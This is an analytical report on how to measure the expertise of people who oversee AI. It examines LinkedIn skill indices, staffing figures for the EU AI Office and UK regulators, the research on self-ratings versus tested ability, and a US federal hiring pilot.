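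A country with an average of 6% scores 1.5 against a benchmark of 4%. If people everywhere start listing 30% more AI skills than they have, and the averages rise in proportion, the figures become 7.8% and 5.2%, and the score stays at 1.5 because the inflation is equal everywhere and cancels out. But if only this country's workers inflate their profiles, the score rises to 1.95 and the country seems to have pulled well ahead. A national campaign urging people to add AI to their profiles could raise the score this way without improving anyone's skills.

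The second step counts an occupation's top 50 skills equally and ignores the rest, so a small rise in claims can move an AI skill from 51st to 50th and suddenly lift the figure for engineers from 8% to 10%. The weighting also favors skills that are typical of a particular occupation. If members in every occupation add "artificial intelligence", it may drop out of the top 50 altogether, and the index would miss the increase whether the claims were empty or reflected real learning.

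The study by Bloom and colleagues tracked job titles and descriptions, whereas the indices use the separate section where members list skills. Members have the same incentive to exaggerate in both, but the study doesn't show whether the skills section is more or less inflated, so it would be wrong to take 30% off these scores based on its findings.

Even an accurate score would be of limited use to someone staffing an authority, because it covers the whole labour market and mostly reflects skills in building or using AI, not in overseeing it.

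### The case for self-listed skills

Despite these problems, the skills people list on their profiles still provide some information. *Multidimensional Skills on LinkedIn Profiles* (Dorn, Schoner and colleagues, 2025) examines the skills that 8.85 million US college graduates listed in 2019, again using data from Revelio Labs. Lisa Simon, who works at Revelio Labs, is a co-author of both studies. The average profile listed 20 skills, and members entered 1.8 million different terms, which the researchers sorted into 48 clusters such as "accounting, financial reporting".

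If the lists were mostly noise or boasting, there would be no reason for them to follow the patterns that economists expect of real skills. They do follow them:

- People aged 23 or 24 listed 14.6 skills on average, and people aged 49 or 50 listed 22.3. The number climbs quickly early in a career and then levels off, as earnings do.
- People who had spent a good part of their careers out of work listed fewer skills than others of the same age. In their thirties, the gap was more than three skills.
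- The kind of skill changed with age too. Skills specific to an occupation made up 10.5% of the list at 23–24 and 25.5% at 39–40.
- People who listed more skills tended to hold better-paid jobs. Skills accounted for more of the differences in pay between jobs than detailed measures of education and experience did.

In the later version of the paper, Dorn and colleagues add that the skill lists substantially improve predictions of pay even when the model already includes education and experience, so the lists contain information that those two measures don't.

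It is harder to say whether the lists measure skill, because the researchers had no test scores or work samples to compare them with. They also lacked data on actual pay. Revelio estimated pay mainly from job title, employer, location and time in the job, and the researchers also tried the average pay for each person's occupation in a census survey. Both methods depend on what the person wrote on the profile, so someone who exaggerated both their title and their skills would still fit the pattern.

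To check that neglected profiles weren't driving the results, Dorn and colleagues repeated the analysis for people who had changed employer in the previous two years, since they must have updated their profiles recently. The results held, but a later finding by Bloom and colleagues makes this check look weaker. Recent job changers are the people who polish the descriptions of their old jobs most, so their profiles are likely to be more flattering as well as more up to date.

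The defence also works much better for groups than for individuals. Some people list "MS Office" while others list Word and Excel separately, and people set very different standards for claiming "public speaking". These differences average out when thousands of people are compared with thousands of others, provided that both groups exaggerate to the same degree. That condition, which Dorn and colleagues state explicitly, is fairly plausible when comparing 35-year-olds with 45-year-olds. It is less plausible when comparing AI specialists with dentists in 2026, because AI specialists have a great deal to gain from fashionable wording and dentists have almost nothing.

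The data are also from 2019, and terms for AI and machine learning weren't among the most common skills in any cluster, so the study can't show what it means when someone lists them now. A reasonable use of skill lists would be to decide whom to interview or test. An authority with 1,000 staff could search their profiles for statistics, auditing and discrimination law, and would probably find some useful people in departments nobody had thought to check.

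### How many people work on this at the AI Office?

Counting staff should be simpler, because it only requires knowing who works at an organisation. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, is a good test because politicians, journalists and campaigners have all counted its staff.

The EU's AI Office was due to open in June 2024 with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, put the number at around 85 about six months before the rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with only about 30 of them implementing the AI Act. The European Commission has since given a figure of more than 125, including administrative assistants, lawyers and economists. In 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge,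 told Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Office therefore seems to have reached its planned opening size about two years late.

The size of the AI safety unit matters more than that of the whole Office for judging who can examine a model. Virkkunen's reply put the unit at over 40 people. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put it at 36 when the Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Those powers include demanding access to models and fining companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Three days after that article, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (ABC News, 2026) described an expansion of the Office by "an additional 38 people" who would monitor AI companies. In October, *The EU AI Act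 Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relayed a *New York Times* figure of about 40 for the safety unit.

These numbers could all be correct. Some people may have left and others joined, or one source may have counted seconded staff and unfilled posts while another didn't. An outsider can't tell whether the 38 are new recruits, who would bring the total from 36 to 74 and roughly double capacity, or the existing unit under a new description.

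Demands for more staff are vague in the same way. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech article, describes an open letter in which eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to increase its staff to 160 by 2030. That is more than four times the 36 people in the article's headline, but about 14% more than the 140 or so who already work in the AI Office. The article also treats the 36 as the team that polices AI across the EU, although national authorities are responsible for most systems, such as a CV sorter.

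Comparisons between institutions are even less reliable. Voss wrote that Britain's AI Safety Institute had over 150 staff, five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight. The fivefold gap comes mostly from dividing the institute's entire staff by only the 30 people at the AI Office who worked on the Act. Dividing by all 85 AI Office staff gives a ratio of about 1.8. The two bodies also do different work, since the British institute (now called the AI Security Institute) tests and studies models but has no law to enforce. Voss may still have been right to argue for a bigger AI Office.

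Some people count years of experience instead of staff. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* credited the British institute with hiring people with more than 50 years of combined technical experience at leading AI companies in under three months. This measure improves on a head count because it distinguishes a senior researcher from an intern. But 50 years could mean ten people with five years each or 25 people with two, and they would have spent that time building AI rather than supervising it.

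Virkkunen also said in the reply that most of the staff had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity", but it is unclear whether this meant most of the 140 or most of the 40. A cybersecurity background is useful for judging whether a model could help someone hack a power station, but it is not much better than a legal background, and possibly worse, for deciding whether a model discriminates against job applicants.

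Head counts also don't show changes in who is on staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that at least two members of the AI Office moved to the British institute in 2025, based on their LinkedIn announcements. If two graduates replaced them, the published head count would stay the same.

### British regulators and company boards

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act and relies mostly on existing regulators. In 2024 the government asked them to publish their approach to AI, including what capability they had, and some gave numbers. Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting, telecoms and online safety, has reported more than 100 technology specialists, including about 60 AI experts. "AI expert" isn't a protected title, so Ofcom decides who counts as one. If another regulator counted only people with a doctorate in machine learning and reported 12, a reader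 couldn't tell which regulator was better equipped.

The most informative answer arguably came from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law and would be the natural body to examine a biased hiring tool. It said that its ability to respond to AI was limited and that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2016. Regulators have a motive to say they are short of money, but outsiders can check a budget in the published accounts.

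The accountancy firm EY reviewed the annual disclosures of Fortune 100 companies and found that 44% mentioned AI when describing directors' qualifications in 2025, up from 26% a year earlier. Some of that increase presumably comes from new directors who know about AI, but some may come from companies adding AI to existing directors' biographies. Investors can tell these apart by comparing the same director's biography in successive years, because filings are dated and companies can't change them unnoticed.

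### When the definition of "expert" is loose

American law already has a disclosure rule for accounting expertise on company boards. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made listed companies disclose whether their audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts, included at least one "financial expert". A company without one has to explain why.

The Securities and Exchange Commission had to decide who qualified, and its first proposal mainly covered people who had worked as accountants, auditors or finance chiefs. Companies objected that there weren't enough such people. The final rule of 2003 also admits those who gained their understanding by supervising someone in such a role or by assessing companies' performance, which lets in many former chief executives. The board decides whether a director meets the definition. Under the rule, the label doesn't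 increase the director's legal liability, so a board that applies the definition loosely adds little legal risk for its expert.

DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?*, examined whether investors value the two kinds of expert equally. For 702 appointments of outside directors to audit committees before the law took effect, they measured how much the company's share price moved over three days, relative to what the wider market's movement would predict. Prices rose when the new director had accounting expertise, but there was no detectable reaction when the director qualified only under the broader definition. The gains were concentrated in companies that were already well governed, perhaps because an expert on a weak board can't change much.

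Share prices reflect what investors believe, and investors can be wrong about who will catch a fraud. The study didn't measure whether accounting experts found more errors. It does show that investors saw a difference between accounting experts and the other directors who qualify as financial experts under the official label. Once nearly every company can name a financial expert, the disclosure does little to distinguish one company from another, and readers have to check the director's CV to find out what expertise the director has.

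A count of "AI experts" on boards or in authorities would have the same problem. Suppose 12 of 100 companies have a director who has tested or audited AI systems, and another 60 have one who has run a business that sells them. A narrow definition that includes only the first group gives a count of 12, while a broader one that includes both gives 72. If the definition changes from narrow to broad between two annual reports, expertise appears to grow sixfold even if no one new is appointed. To make the count meaningful, a regulator should define an expert by what the person has done, such as having led at least three reviews of AI systems, and publish how many people meet each part of the definition.

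### Scoring countries from their documents

Some international rankings score countries without counting people. The consultancy Oxford Insights publishes a Government AI Readiness Index that scores most of the world's countries on dozens of indicators. A country earns points for having published a national AI strategy, and other indicators use data on things like internet access and digital public services. A researcher can read a strategy from anywhere, while measuring the skill of officials in 190 countries would take years, and most officials would refuse.

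A government's AI strategy is evidence that it has thought about AI and was willing to make a public commitment, but much weaker evidence that anyone can do the work. An index that scores only the text of strategies would credit a country for promising to train 500 inspectors by 2028, whether or not the training happened. It would give a lower score to a country with 20 excellent inspectors and no strategy.

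Documents are also easy to game. Consultants write strategies for many governments, and a language model can now draft one in a few minutes that covers every heading in an index's scoring guide. Researchers could learn more by checking, two or three years later, which of a strategy's promises the government had kept.

### What a head count can settle

Staff counts are most informative when they are low. If an authority has nobody who can rerun a statistical analysis, the count alone is enough to show that it can't properly check a bias audit. It would have to hire someone, borrow someone from another authority or pay an outside expert. To show such gaps, the count has to be broken down by the competences that the law requires, because a total of 40 could consist of 25 lawyers, 15 security engineers and no statisticians.

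Low counts can also show that staff don't have enough time for the work. A unit of 36 people, each working 220 days a year, has about 7,900 working days. If a thorough evaluation of one model took 240 of those days (an invented figure, equal to six people working for 40 days), the unit could do 33 a year if it did nothing else. If half its time went on meetings, guidance, complaints and court cases, it could do 16. An authority will know its own figure for days per evaluation and could publish it with the head count. Anyone could then compare the number of reviews the staff can do with the number the law requires.

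This kind of argument sets an upper limit that holds even if every member of staff is brilliant. It is probably the strongest use of the AI Office figures. A campaigner can argue that the safety unit is too small without knowing how good its people are, and the calculation comes out about the same whether the unit has 36 people or 40.

A high staff count doesn't guarantee that an authority will find the flaws in the audits it checks. Suppose an authority's ten reviewers check 200 audits a year in total, 20 of which have a serious flaw, and catch 40% of the flaws. They find 8 and miss 12. If the authority doubles its staff by hiring people of the same standard, it can check 400 audits with 40 flaws, of which it will find 16 and miss 24. Its annual report will show twice as many experts and twice as many problems found, but a flawed audit that a reviewer checks will still have a 60% chance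 of getting through. Nobody will know that unless someone measures the share of flaws that reviewers catch.

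## Self-ratings compared with test results

For decades, psychologists have asked people how good they are at something and then tested them on it, which provides a check on self-ratings that LinkedIn profiles and head counts lack. Their subjects have been students, teachers, job applicants and office staff. Nobody seems to have run such a study on people who regulate or audit AI, so the findings below are a general guide to how far to trust a skills questionnaire.

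### Claiming experience of tasks that don't exist

In 1984 the psychologists Anderson, Warner and Spencer reported on a self-assessment form for people applying for jobs with the state of Colorado. Applicants rated their experience of a list of work tasks, some of which, such as "matrixing solvency files", did not exist. About 45% of the applicants claimed experience of at least one made-up task. Applicants who claimed more of the made-up tasks tended to do worse on a typing test.

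Typing is only one skill, and people who tick a false item aren't always lying. Morgeson, Delaney-Klinger and colleagues (2004) note in *Self-Presentation Processes in Job Analysis* that another team used invented items to catch careless readers, and that both teams found an "alarming number" of people endorsing them. An official who claims to have "reconciled disparity ledgers", an invented task, may be boasting, may have skimmed the form, or may think a disparity ledger is another name for a table of selection rates.

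The wording of a question also affects how many people say yes. In a field experiment, Morgeson and colleagues asked employees which statements applied to their jobs, wording the same content either as a task ("performs mental calculations") or as an ability ("ability to perform mental calculations"). Employees endorsed more abilities than tasks, and the extra endorsements were for things that weren't essential to the job. Abilities are harder for others to check than tasks, and they sound more flattering. These employees were describing jobs they already had, so they had less to gain from exaggerating than an applicant would.

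The EU's AI Act requires national authorities' staff to have an "in-depth understanding" of AI. If a form asks officials whether they have this understanding, more will probably say yes than if it asks whether they have ever recalculated selection rates from an employer's raw data.

### How closely self-ratings follow ability

In 1982, Mabe and West pooled 267 correlations between self-rated and measured ability from 55 studies. The average was 0.29, though the correlations varied considerably. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies), including Mabe and West's. These meta-analyses covered schoolwork, sport, medicine, memory and office jobs, and the average was again 0.29.

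A correlation of 0.29 means that self-ratings make predictions of test scores only slightly more accurate. If officials' scores on a test of oversight have a standard deviation of 10 points, predicting the average score for every official will typically be off by about 10 points. Using their self-ratings as well reduces the typical error to about 9.6 points.

Zell and Krizan also looked at when self-ratings work better:

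| What people rated or did | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Rated a specific skill | 0.28 |
| Rated a broad ability | 0.18 |
| Familiar task | 0.32 |
| Unfamiliar task | 0.26 |
| Simple task | 0.32 |
| Highly complex task | 0.20 |
| Objective test | 0.30 |
| Marks or ratings from another person | 0.22 |

The figures for familiarity and complexity come from only two meta-analyses each, so the differences may be partly due to chance. The highest and lowest correlations among the 22 meta-analyses are more informative. The highest was 0.63, for language skill, and the lowest was 0.09, for nonverbal skills such as telling from someone's face whether they are lying. People who speak a foreign language badly can tell when listeners don't understand them, but people who are bad at spotting lies rarely find out that they missed one.

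A larger and more recent analysis, Li and Zhang's *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* (2021), found a lower correlation for language learners, 0.47, which is still well above the usual figure. The correlation also depended on whether learners had explicit criteria for rating themselves and training in how to do it. An authority that insists on using self-ratings could provide both.

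Judging one's own skill at AI oversight seems more like judging one's skill at detecting lies than at speaking a foreign language. The work is complex and often unfamiliar, and an official who approves a flawed audit may never learn of the mistake. I expect a correlation between self-ratings and test results of about 0.2 or below, though this is a guess based on other kinds of work. Doing more reviews may not make self-ratings more accurate. Self-ratings made after a test were hardly more accurate than those made before it (0.29 against 0.27), presumably because people finish a test without learning which answers were wrong.

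The correlation is low partly because the tests are not perfectly reliable. In the ten meta-analyses that reported figures with and without a correction for this, the average correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.35. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (Heidemeier and Moser, 2009) found a similar correlation between employees' and supervisors' ratings of the same employee's work: 0.22, or 0.34 after correction. Supervisors misjudge people too, so the low figure doesn't prove that the employees were wrong.

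### Errors that an employer can and can't subtract

None of these correlations shows whether people overrate themselves. If everyone rated themselves exactly 20 points too high, the correlation would be a perfect 1. Suppose two authorities each have four officials with the same test scores:

| Official | Test score | Self-rating at authority 1 | Self-rating at authority 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 60 |
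| B | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| D | 70 | 90 | 70 |

Officials at both authorities overrate themselves by 20 points on average. At authority 1, subtracting 20 from each self-rating gives everyone's exact score. At authority 2, where the correlation is 0.2, the same subtraction gives the right average, 55, but B still looks like the best of the four, and D, who is actually the best, still looks second worst. Adding or subtracting the same number for everyone can't correct this because it doesn't change the ranking.

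Self-ratings are more useful for estimating a group's average than for choosing individuals, provided that someone knows how much the group exaggerates. An authority with 1,000 staff could measure this by testing 100 of them at random, but those test scores alone would estimate the average almost as well as the scores and self-ratings together.

The upward shift also varies by task and person. *Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment* (Moore and Small, 2007) describes how people think they are better than others at easy tasks and worse at difficult ones. This can happen without vanity, because people know more about themselves than about others. Someone who does very well at an easy task reasonably assumes that others did less well, without realising how easy everyone found it. Officials might therefore overrate their rank among colleagues at reading an audit summary and underrate it at rerunning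 the analysis. Subtracting 20 points from both ratings to correct for overrating would then make the second less accurate.

Men also tend to rate themselves higher than equally skilled women do. Das, Leduc and Guha (2026), in *Conditional Endorsement*, analysed results from 10,455 Canadian adults who took the OECD's tests of literacy, numeracy and problem solving and then estimated what share of the questions they had got right. About 69% chose one of the top two of five bands, meaning more than 60% correct. Among people with the same measured skill, effort and background, the odds that a woman would choose a higher band were about half those of a man. In Exley and Kessler's *The Gender Gap in Self-Promotion*, a similar gap disappeared when men and women rated other people's performance instead of their own. This evidence suggests that an authority that picked its AI reviewers by self-rating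 would pass over some women in favour of men who were no more skilled.

### The Dunning–Kruger effect and the objection to it

*Unskilled and unaware of it* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) is the source of the well-known idea that the least competent people are the most overconfident. In tests of humour, grammar and logic, the lowest-scoring quarter of participants averaged the 12th percentile but guessed that they were at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people often need the same skills to recognise a right answer as to produce one. If that holds for AI oversight, the weakest reviewers will also be the least likely to notice that they need help.

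The usual graph of the effect sorts people into quarters by test score and plots each quarter's average guess. The bottom quarter guesses far too high, and the top quarter guesses slightly too low. Critics object on statistical grounds that this graph would appear even if low scorers were no worse than others at judging themselves.

Suppose everyone guesses their percentile rank by the same rule: they start at 50 and move 3 points towards their true rank for every 10 points it is from 50. The bottom quarter, whose average rank is 12.5, guesses about 39 on average, and the top quarter, whose average rank is 87.5, guesses about 61. The guesses are less extreme than the true ranks because the two are only loosely related, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Now suppose everyone also adds 15 points, because most people like to think they are better than average. The bottom quarter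 then guesses 54, which is 41 points too high, and the top quarter guesses 76, which is 11 points too low. The result closely resembles the famous Dunning-Kruger graph, even though everyone uses the same rule.

Luck on the test makes the pattern stronger. Some people score in the bottom quarter because they did worse than usual that day, and their guess may fairly describe how they usually do. Researchers can deal with this by grouping people by their scores on one test and comparing their guesses with their scores on another.

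Kruger and Dunning returned to the question with Ehrlinger, Johnson and others in *Why the Unskilled Are Unaware* (2008). They found that poor performers also overrated themselves in real-world settings, and did so even when they could earn money for accuracy. Careless guessing or showing off to the researchers is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The findings don't fully answer the objection, since a weak correlation between self-ratings and test results and a general upward shift in self-ratings could both persist even when people are paid for accuracy.

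A better test is whether low scorers' judgements are worse than a single rule for all scorers would predict. Gignac and Zajenkowski checked this in 2020 with 929 people who had rated their own intelligence and taken a test of it, and found almost no sign of an extra deficit among low scorers. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths reran the grammar and logic studies in 2021 with much larger samples, and concluded that low scorers were somewhat worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The extra deficit is probably real for some tasks, but much smaller than the original graph suggests. The Canadian data can't show whether it exists, because Das and colleagues counted people as over-confident only by comparison with others of the same skill, so about 10% qualified at every level by design.

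Whatever the cause, people with low scores overrate themselves by more than people with high scores, and their self-ratings look much like everyone else's. An employer mainly needs to know the cause to decide what to do about it. If low scorers lack the skill to see their own mistakes, training them in the work should make their self-ratings more accurate, as Kruger and Dunning reported it did. If the graph mostly reflects a weak correlation between self-ratings and scores, everyone needs feedback, including the best reviewers, who may be deferring to less able colleagues.

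### Self-rated AI literacy

Most research on people's understanding of AI has relied on self-ratings. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tomáš Lintner's 2024 review found 16 scales of AI literacy, of which only three tested performance. The other 13 asked people to agree or disagree with statements about themselves.

In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave 288 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan 15 self-rating items, such as "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks", and 25 multiple-choice questions. Both sets covered the same four areas: understanding AI, using it, evaluating it and AI ethics. In one multiple-choice question, the teachers had to pick which of four classroom tasks called for a high "temperature", the setting that makes a chatbot's answers more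 varied.

After dropping items that worked badly, the researchers had four self-rating scores and three test scores for each teacher. The 12 correlations between self-ratings and test scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, and the highest was between self-rated and tested understanding of concepts. The correlation closest to oversight, between teachers' ratings of how well they evaluate AI and their test scores on judging what AI can do, was 0.10. Both measures were reasonably reliable, and correcting for measurement error would raise this correlation only to about 0.12, so noise doesn't explain the weak relationship.

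The researchers then used a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of scores, and found six profiles:

| Self-ratings | Test scores | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| High | Lower | 43 |
| Fairly high | Similarly high | 40 |
| Average | Fairly strong | 47 |
| Near average | Near average | 62 |
| Near average | Near average | 37 |
| Low | Near average | 59 |

Zhang and colleagues rescaled every score to put the average teacher at zero, so "high" means high compared with the other teachers. On this scale, 59 teachers underrated themselves and 43 overrated themselves. These counts don't show whether teachers as a group are modest about AI, because the table would look the same if all 288 had exaggerated equally. The table does show that a school which picked its AI lead from the teachers with the highest self-ratings could easily end up with one of the 43 who overrated themselves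 instead of one of the 40 whose test results were also high.

Training was not clearly linked to more accurate self-ratings. Zhang and colleagues separately analysed teachers with and without previous AI literacy training. Of the 186 with training, 75 fell into a group that mildly overrated itself. The researchers found no such group among the 102 without training, though a third of those rated themselves as average and scored slightly below it. They nonetheless suggest that training helps to prevent extreme mismatches, since only the untrained teachers included a group that rated itself low and also scored low. The teachers weren't assigned to training at random, so neither pattern shows the effect of training.

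*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a classroom trial that compared pupils' self-reports with what they did. In the trial, 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15 solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. The researchers recorded whether pupils accepted the prompt, whether they asked a follow-up question and whether they judged the chatbot's reply correctly. Pupils who were better at telling good prompts from bad ones got better marks. Marks didn't correlate with pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI (a correlation of 0.01) or about how they monitor their own thinking (0.04). The questionnaires didn't reliably predict pupils' behaviour either.

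This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the AI questionnaire covered attitudes, such as trust in ChatGPT and views of its usefulness, more than skill, and nobody had validated it for this age group. With only 116 pupils, a true correlation of up to about 0.19 could have come out as 0.01, so the result is compatible with the Taiwanese results. *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (Hosseini, 2026) found a correlation of −0.39 between self-rated and tested AI knowledge, but in a class of 13 students that could well be chance.

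Two days before the French trial, 76 of the 116 pupils attended a two-hour workshop on questioning a chatbot's answers. When they had accepted a bad prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Yet their questionnaire answers barely changed between the start and the end of the trial. Whole classes attended the workshop together, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But anyone who evaluated the workshop by questionnaire would have concluded that it did very little. Firms that train staff to comply with the AI Act's article on AI literacy, and then ask them how much they learned, could also underestimate or overestimate the training's effect.

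### Tests of AI knowledge

There are better measures of AI skill than self-ratings. Jin and colleagues tried out the Generative AI Literacy Test (GLAT), which has 20 multiple-choice questions, on 355 students in higher education. GLAT scores predicted how well students did on tasks with a chatbot better than the students' own ratings of their skill with ChatGPT did. Markus and colleagues developed AICOS, a test for schools and workplaces that draws on 15 earlier measures of AI competence, and checked it on 514 people.

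An employer could use either test now and would learn more from it than from a self-rating form, but both mostly measure knowledge. Zhang and colleagues object that some GLAT questions, such as those on how models split text into pieces, may test whether people know the jargon rather than whether they can use AI sensibly. Peh and colleagues point out that knowing that AI models make things up is different from catching an invented fact in one's own work under time pressure. To test for that skill, testers have to give candidates a piece of the real work and decide whether to let them use AI for it.

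If candidates use AI, they may judge their own performance less accurately. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (2026), Fernandes and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and let them use ChatGPT. They got about 3 more right than people normally do without it, but overestimated their scores by about 4. The Dunning–Kruger pattern usually seen on this test disappeared, and people overrated themselves at every level of performance. A second study with 452 people gave similar results.

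People with higher AI literacy were more confident but less accurate in judging how they had done. The researchers measured AI literacy with a self-rating scale. Some news reports concluded that understanding AI makes people overconfident, but the finding could equally mean that people who rate themselves highly on one questionnaire also do so on the next. The overestimate of 4 points doesn't have this problem, since it compares people's guesses with their marks. This overestimate matters for any supervisor who now checks audits with an AI assistant, because a review that reads well may feel more thorough than it was.

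### Using invented terms to correct for exaggeration

Overclaiming scales developed from Anderson, Warner and Spencer's method of adding invented tasks. People see a list of terms, say which ones they know, and lose credit for claiming to know terms that don't exist.

Suppose a form lists 15 real terms from AI auditing and 5 invented ones. One official claims to know 12 of the real terms and none of the invented ones. Another claims to know all 15 real terms and 3 of the invented ones. Counting only the real terms ranks the second official higher. A simple alternative is to subtract the share of invented terms claimed from the share of real terms claimed, which gives the first official 0.80 − 0 = 0.80 and the second 1.00 − 0.60 = 0.40. Because this score estimates each person's exaggeration separately, it can improve the ranking as well as the average, whereas taking 20 points off everyone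 would leave the ranking unchanged.

The method is crude when the list is short, though. With 5 invented terms, carelessly ticking one lowers the score as much as ticking 3 real terms raises it. The method also assumes that people who claim an invented term exaggerate their knowledge of the real ones to a similar degree. Researchers disagree about how well overclaiming identifies job applicants who fake their answers, and the results probably depend on how much applicants want the job and whether the terms seem relevant to it.

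Real knowledge can also lead people to overclaim. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning showed in 2015 that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about personal finance were more likely to claim to know invented financial terms, even after controlling for their actual knowledge. Warning people that some terms were invented didn't remove the effect in their studies. A specialist who has half-heard of hundreds of AI methods may sincerely believe they have heard of an invented one, such as "gradient escrow".

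New AI terms appear so often that an invented one might become the name of a real product within a year, and the form would then penalise the best-informed people. An applicant filling it in at home can ask a chatbot which terms exist. Once people learn that some of the terms are fake, cautious applicants will claim only those they are certain about, whatever their skill. An authority could reasonably use invented terms once, in an anonymous staff survey, to estimate roughly how much its people exaggerate, but I wouldn't use them to decide whom to hire. Even a perfect correction for exaggeration would show only which terms people recognise.

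### Surveys by companies that sell tests

Companies that sell training and tests publish much more dramatic figures. According to Pluralsight's *Don't ask, test* (2025), 79% of people and 91% of top executives overstate their AI expertise. Pluralsight recommends "expert-designed skill assessments", which it sells.

Pluralsight's commercial interest doesn't make its figure wrong, and its advice to test people is much the same as what the academic studies suggest. But the 79% is also self-reported. It comes from people admitting in a survey that they exaggerate, not from comparing their claims with their test results. It could include both people who once pretended to follow a meeting about AI agents and people who invented a qualification. The figure for executives might mean that they exaggerate more, or that they have less to lose by admitting it.

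Pluralsight attributes people's exaggeration of their AI skills partly to fear for their jobs and partly to the Dunning–Kruger effect. The first explanation is more plausible, because people admitted in its survey to exaggerating, and those subject to the Dunning–Kruger effect don't know that they are overrating themselves. Pluralsight also reports that 92% of professionals are confident in their AI skills, while 88% think that their colleagues' lack of skill is holding projects back. Both could be true if most teams have one or two people who struggle.

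A company that runs both surveys and skill tests is well placed to improve on this. It could ask its customers' staff to predict their scores before a test, then publish the predictions next to the results, separately for each job. If some of those customers were regulators or audit firms, this would be the first such evidence about them.

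## Hiring experiments and the worth of certificates

Employers have to act on some evidence of skill, however weak. In several studies, researchers changed what employers knew about applicants and then recorded whom they chose. None of the jobs involved overseeing AI, but AI authorities and audit firms receive much the same evidence from applicants: questionnaires, cover letters and certificates.

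### Replacing the questionnaire with specialists

Applicants for US federal jobs usually rate their own skills on a questionnaire. Human resources (HR) staff compare the answers with each applicant's résumé and send the hiring manager a list of people who qualify, and the manager can reject everyone on it.

In 2019 the U.S. Digital Service (USDS), a technology team in the White House, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's HR agency, tried out a replacement. The Department of Health and Human Services wanted up to ten IT specialists, and the National Park Service, part of the Department of the Interior, wanted up to seven system administrators. USDS's *SME-QA Hiring Pilot* (2019) describes the process, whose initials stand for "subject matter expert qualification assessments":

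1. Eight specialists in each department, who did this kind of work or managed people who did, met HR staff for 9 to 12 hours to agree on the skills the job needed and draft interview questions.
2. Specialists read the first two or three pages of each applicant's work history. If two of them disagreed, a third decided.
3. Applicants who passed had a phone interview about the breadth of their knowledge. Those who passed that had another about its depth.
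4. HR staff checked that the specialists had given a reason for each rejection, but deferred to them on technical matters. Only then did the manager get a list.

| | Health and Human Services | Interior |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 164 | 224 |
| Passed the résumé review | 103 | 78 |
| Passed the first interview | 54 | 38 |
| Passed the second interview and so qualified | 36 (22%) | 25 (11%) |
| Selected by managers | 7 | 13 |
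| Share who qualified in earlier rounds | 51% | 95% |
| Selected in earlier rounds | 3 of 124 | 0 of 73 |

The earlier figures for Health and Human Services are averages over five hiring rounds. Interior's come from a single round.

About two-thirds of the people whose résumés the specialists had approved failed the interviews. If the interviews were accurate, even an expert can't tell much from a résumé about whether its author can do the job.

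USDS had two HR officers apply the specialists' criteria to all 388 résumés. Their decisions differed from the specialists' and varied widely from each other. The specialists sometimes disagreed too. At Health and Human Services, 27% of résumé reviews needed a third opinion, compared with 20% at Interior, which trained its reviewers for an extra hour and dropped the "borderline" rating.

### How much the pilots prove

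A lower pass rate doesn't show that a process is more accurate. An agency that made every applicant win three coin tosses in a row would pass 12.5% of them, close to Interior's 11%. The share of qualified people whom managers select also rises when the list gets shorter, even if they select the same number. If Health and Human Services had again selected three people, but from a list of 36 instead of 124, the share would have risen from 2% to 8%.

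The number of selections is more informative, since managers could have turned everyone down, as Interior's managers did in the earlier round. But that number also depends on how many jobs are open. Each pilot needed at least five vacancies, and earlier rounds may have had fewer. Interior selected 13 people for seven posts because it shared its list with other offices after filling its own posts.

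The before-and-after comparison has other weaknesses. Nobody assigned hiring rounds to the old or new process at random. USDS looked for agencies that had received lists with no qualified candidates, so those agencies' next round would probably have gone better anyway. USDS also managed the projects and advertised the jobs, including to the roughly 500,000 Twitter followers of its head, Matt Cutts.

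To protect the specialists' time, each announcement closed at midnight on the day it reached 100 applications, which took no more than two days. USDS's *SME-QA Hiring Pilot Final Report* (2019) acknowledges that this favours people who apply fastest or hear about the job in advance over the most qualified.

The biggest gap is that the reports on the pilots don't cover how the 20 people selected performed in their jobs, so they can't show whether the specialists picked better workers. Selection shows that managers were willing to hire, but not that the people they selected were excellent. At Interior, the specialists' interviews put only one of the 25 qualified applicants in the top category, so at least 12 of the 13 people selected came from lower ones.

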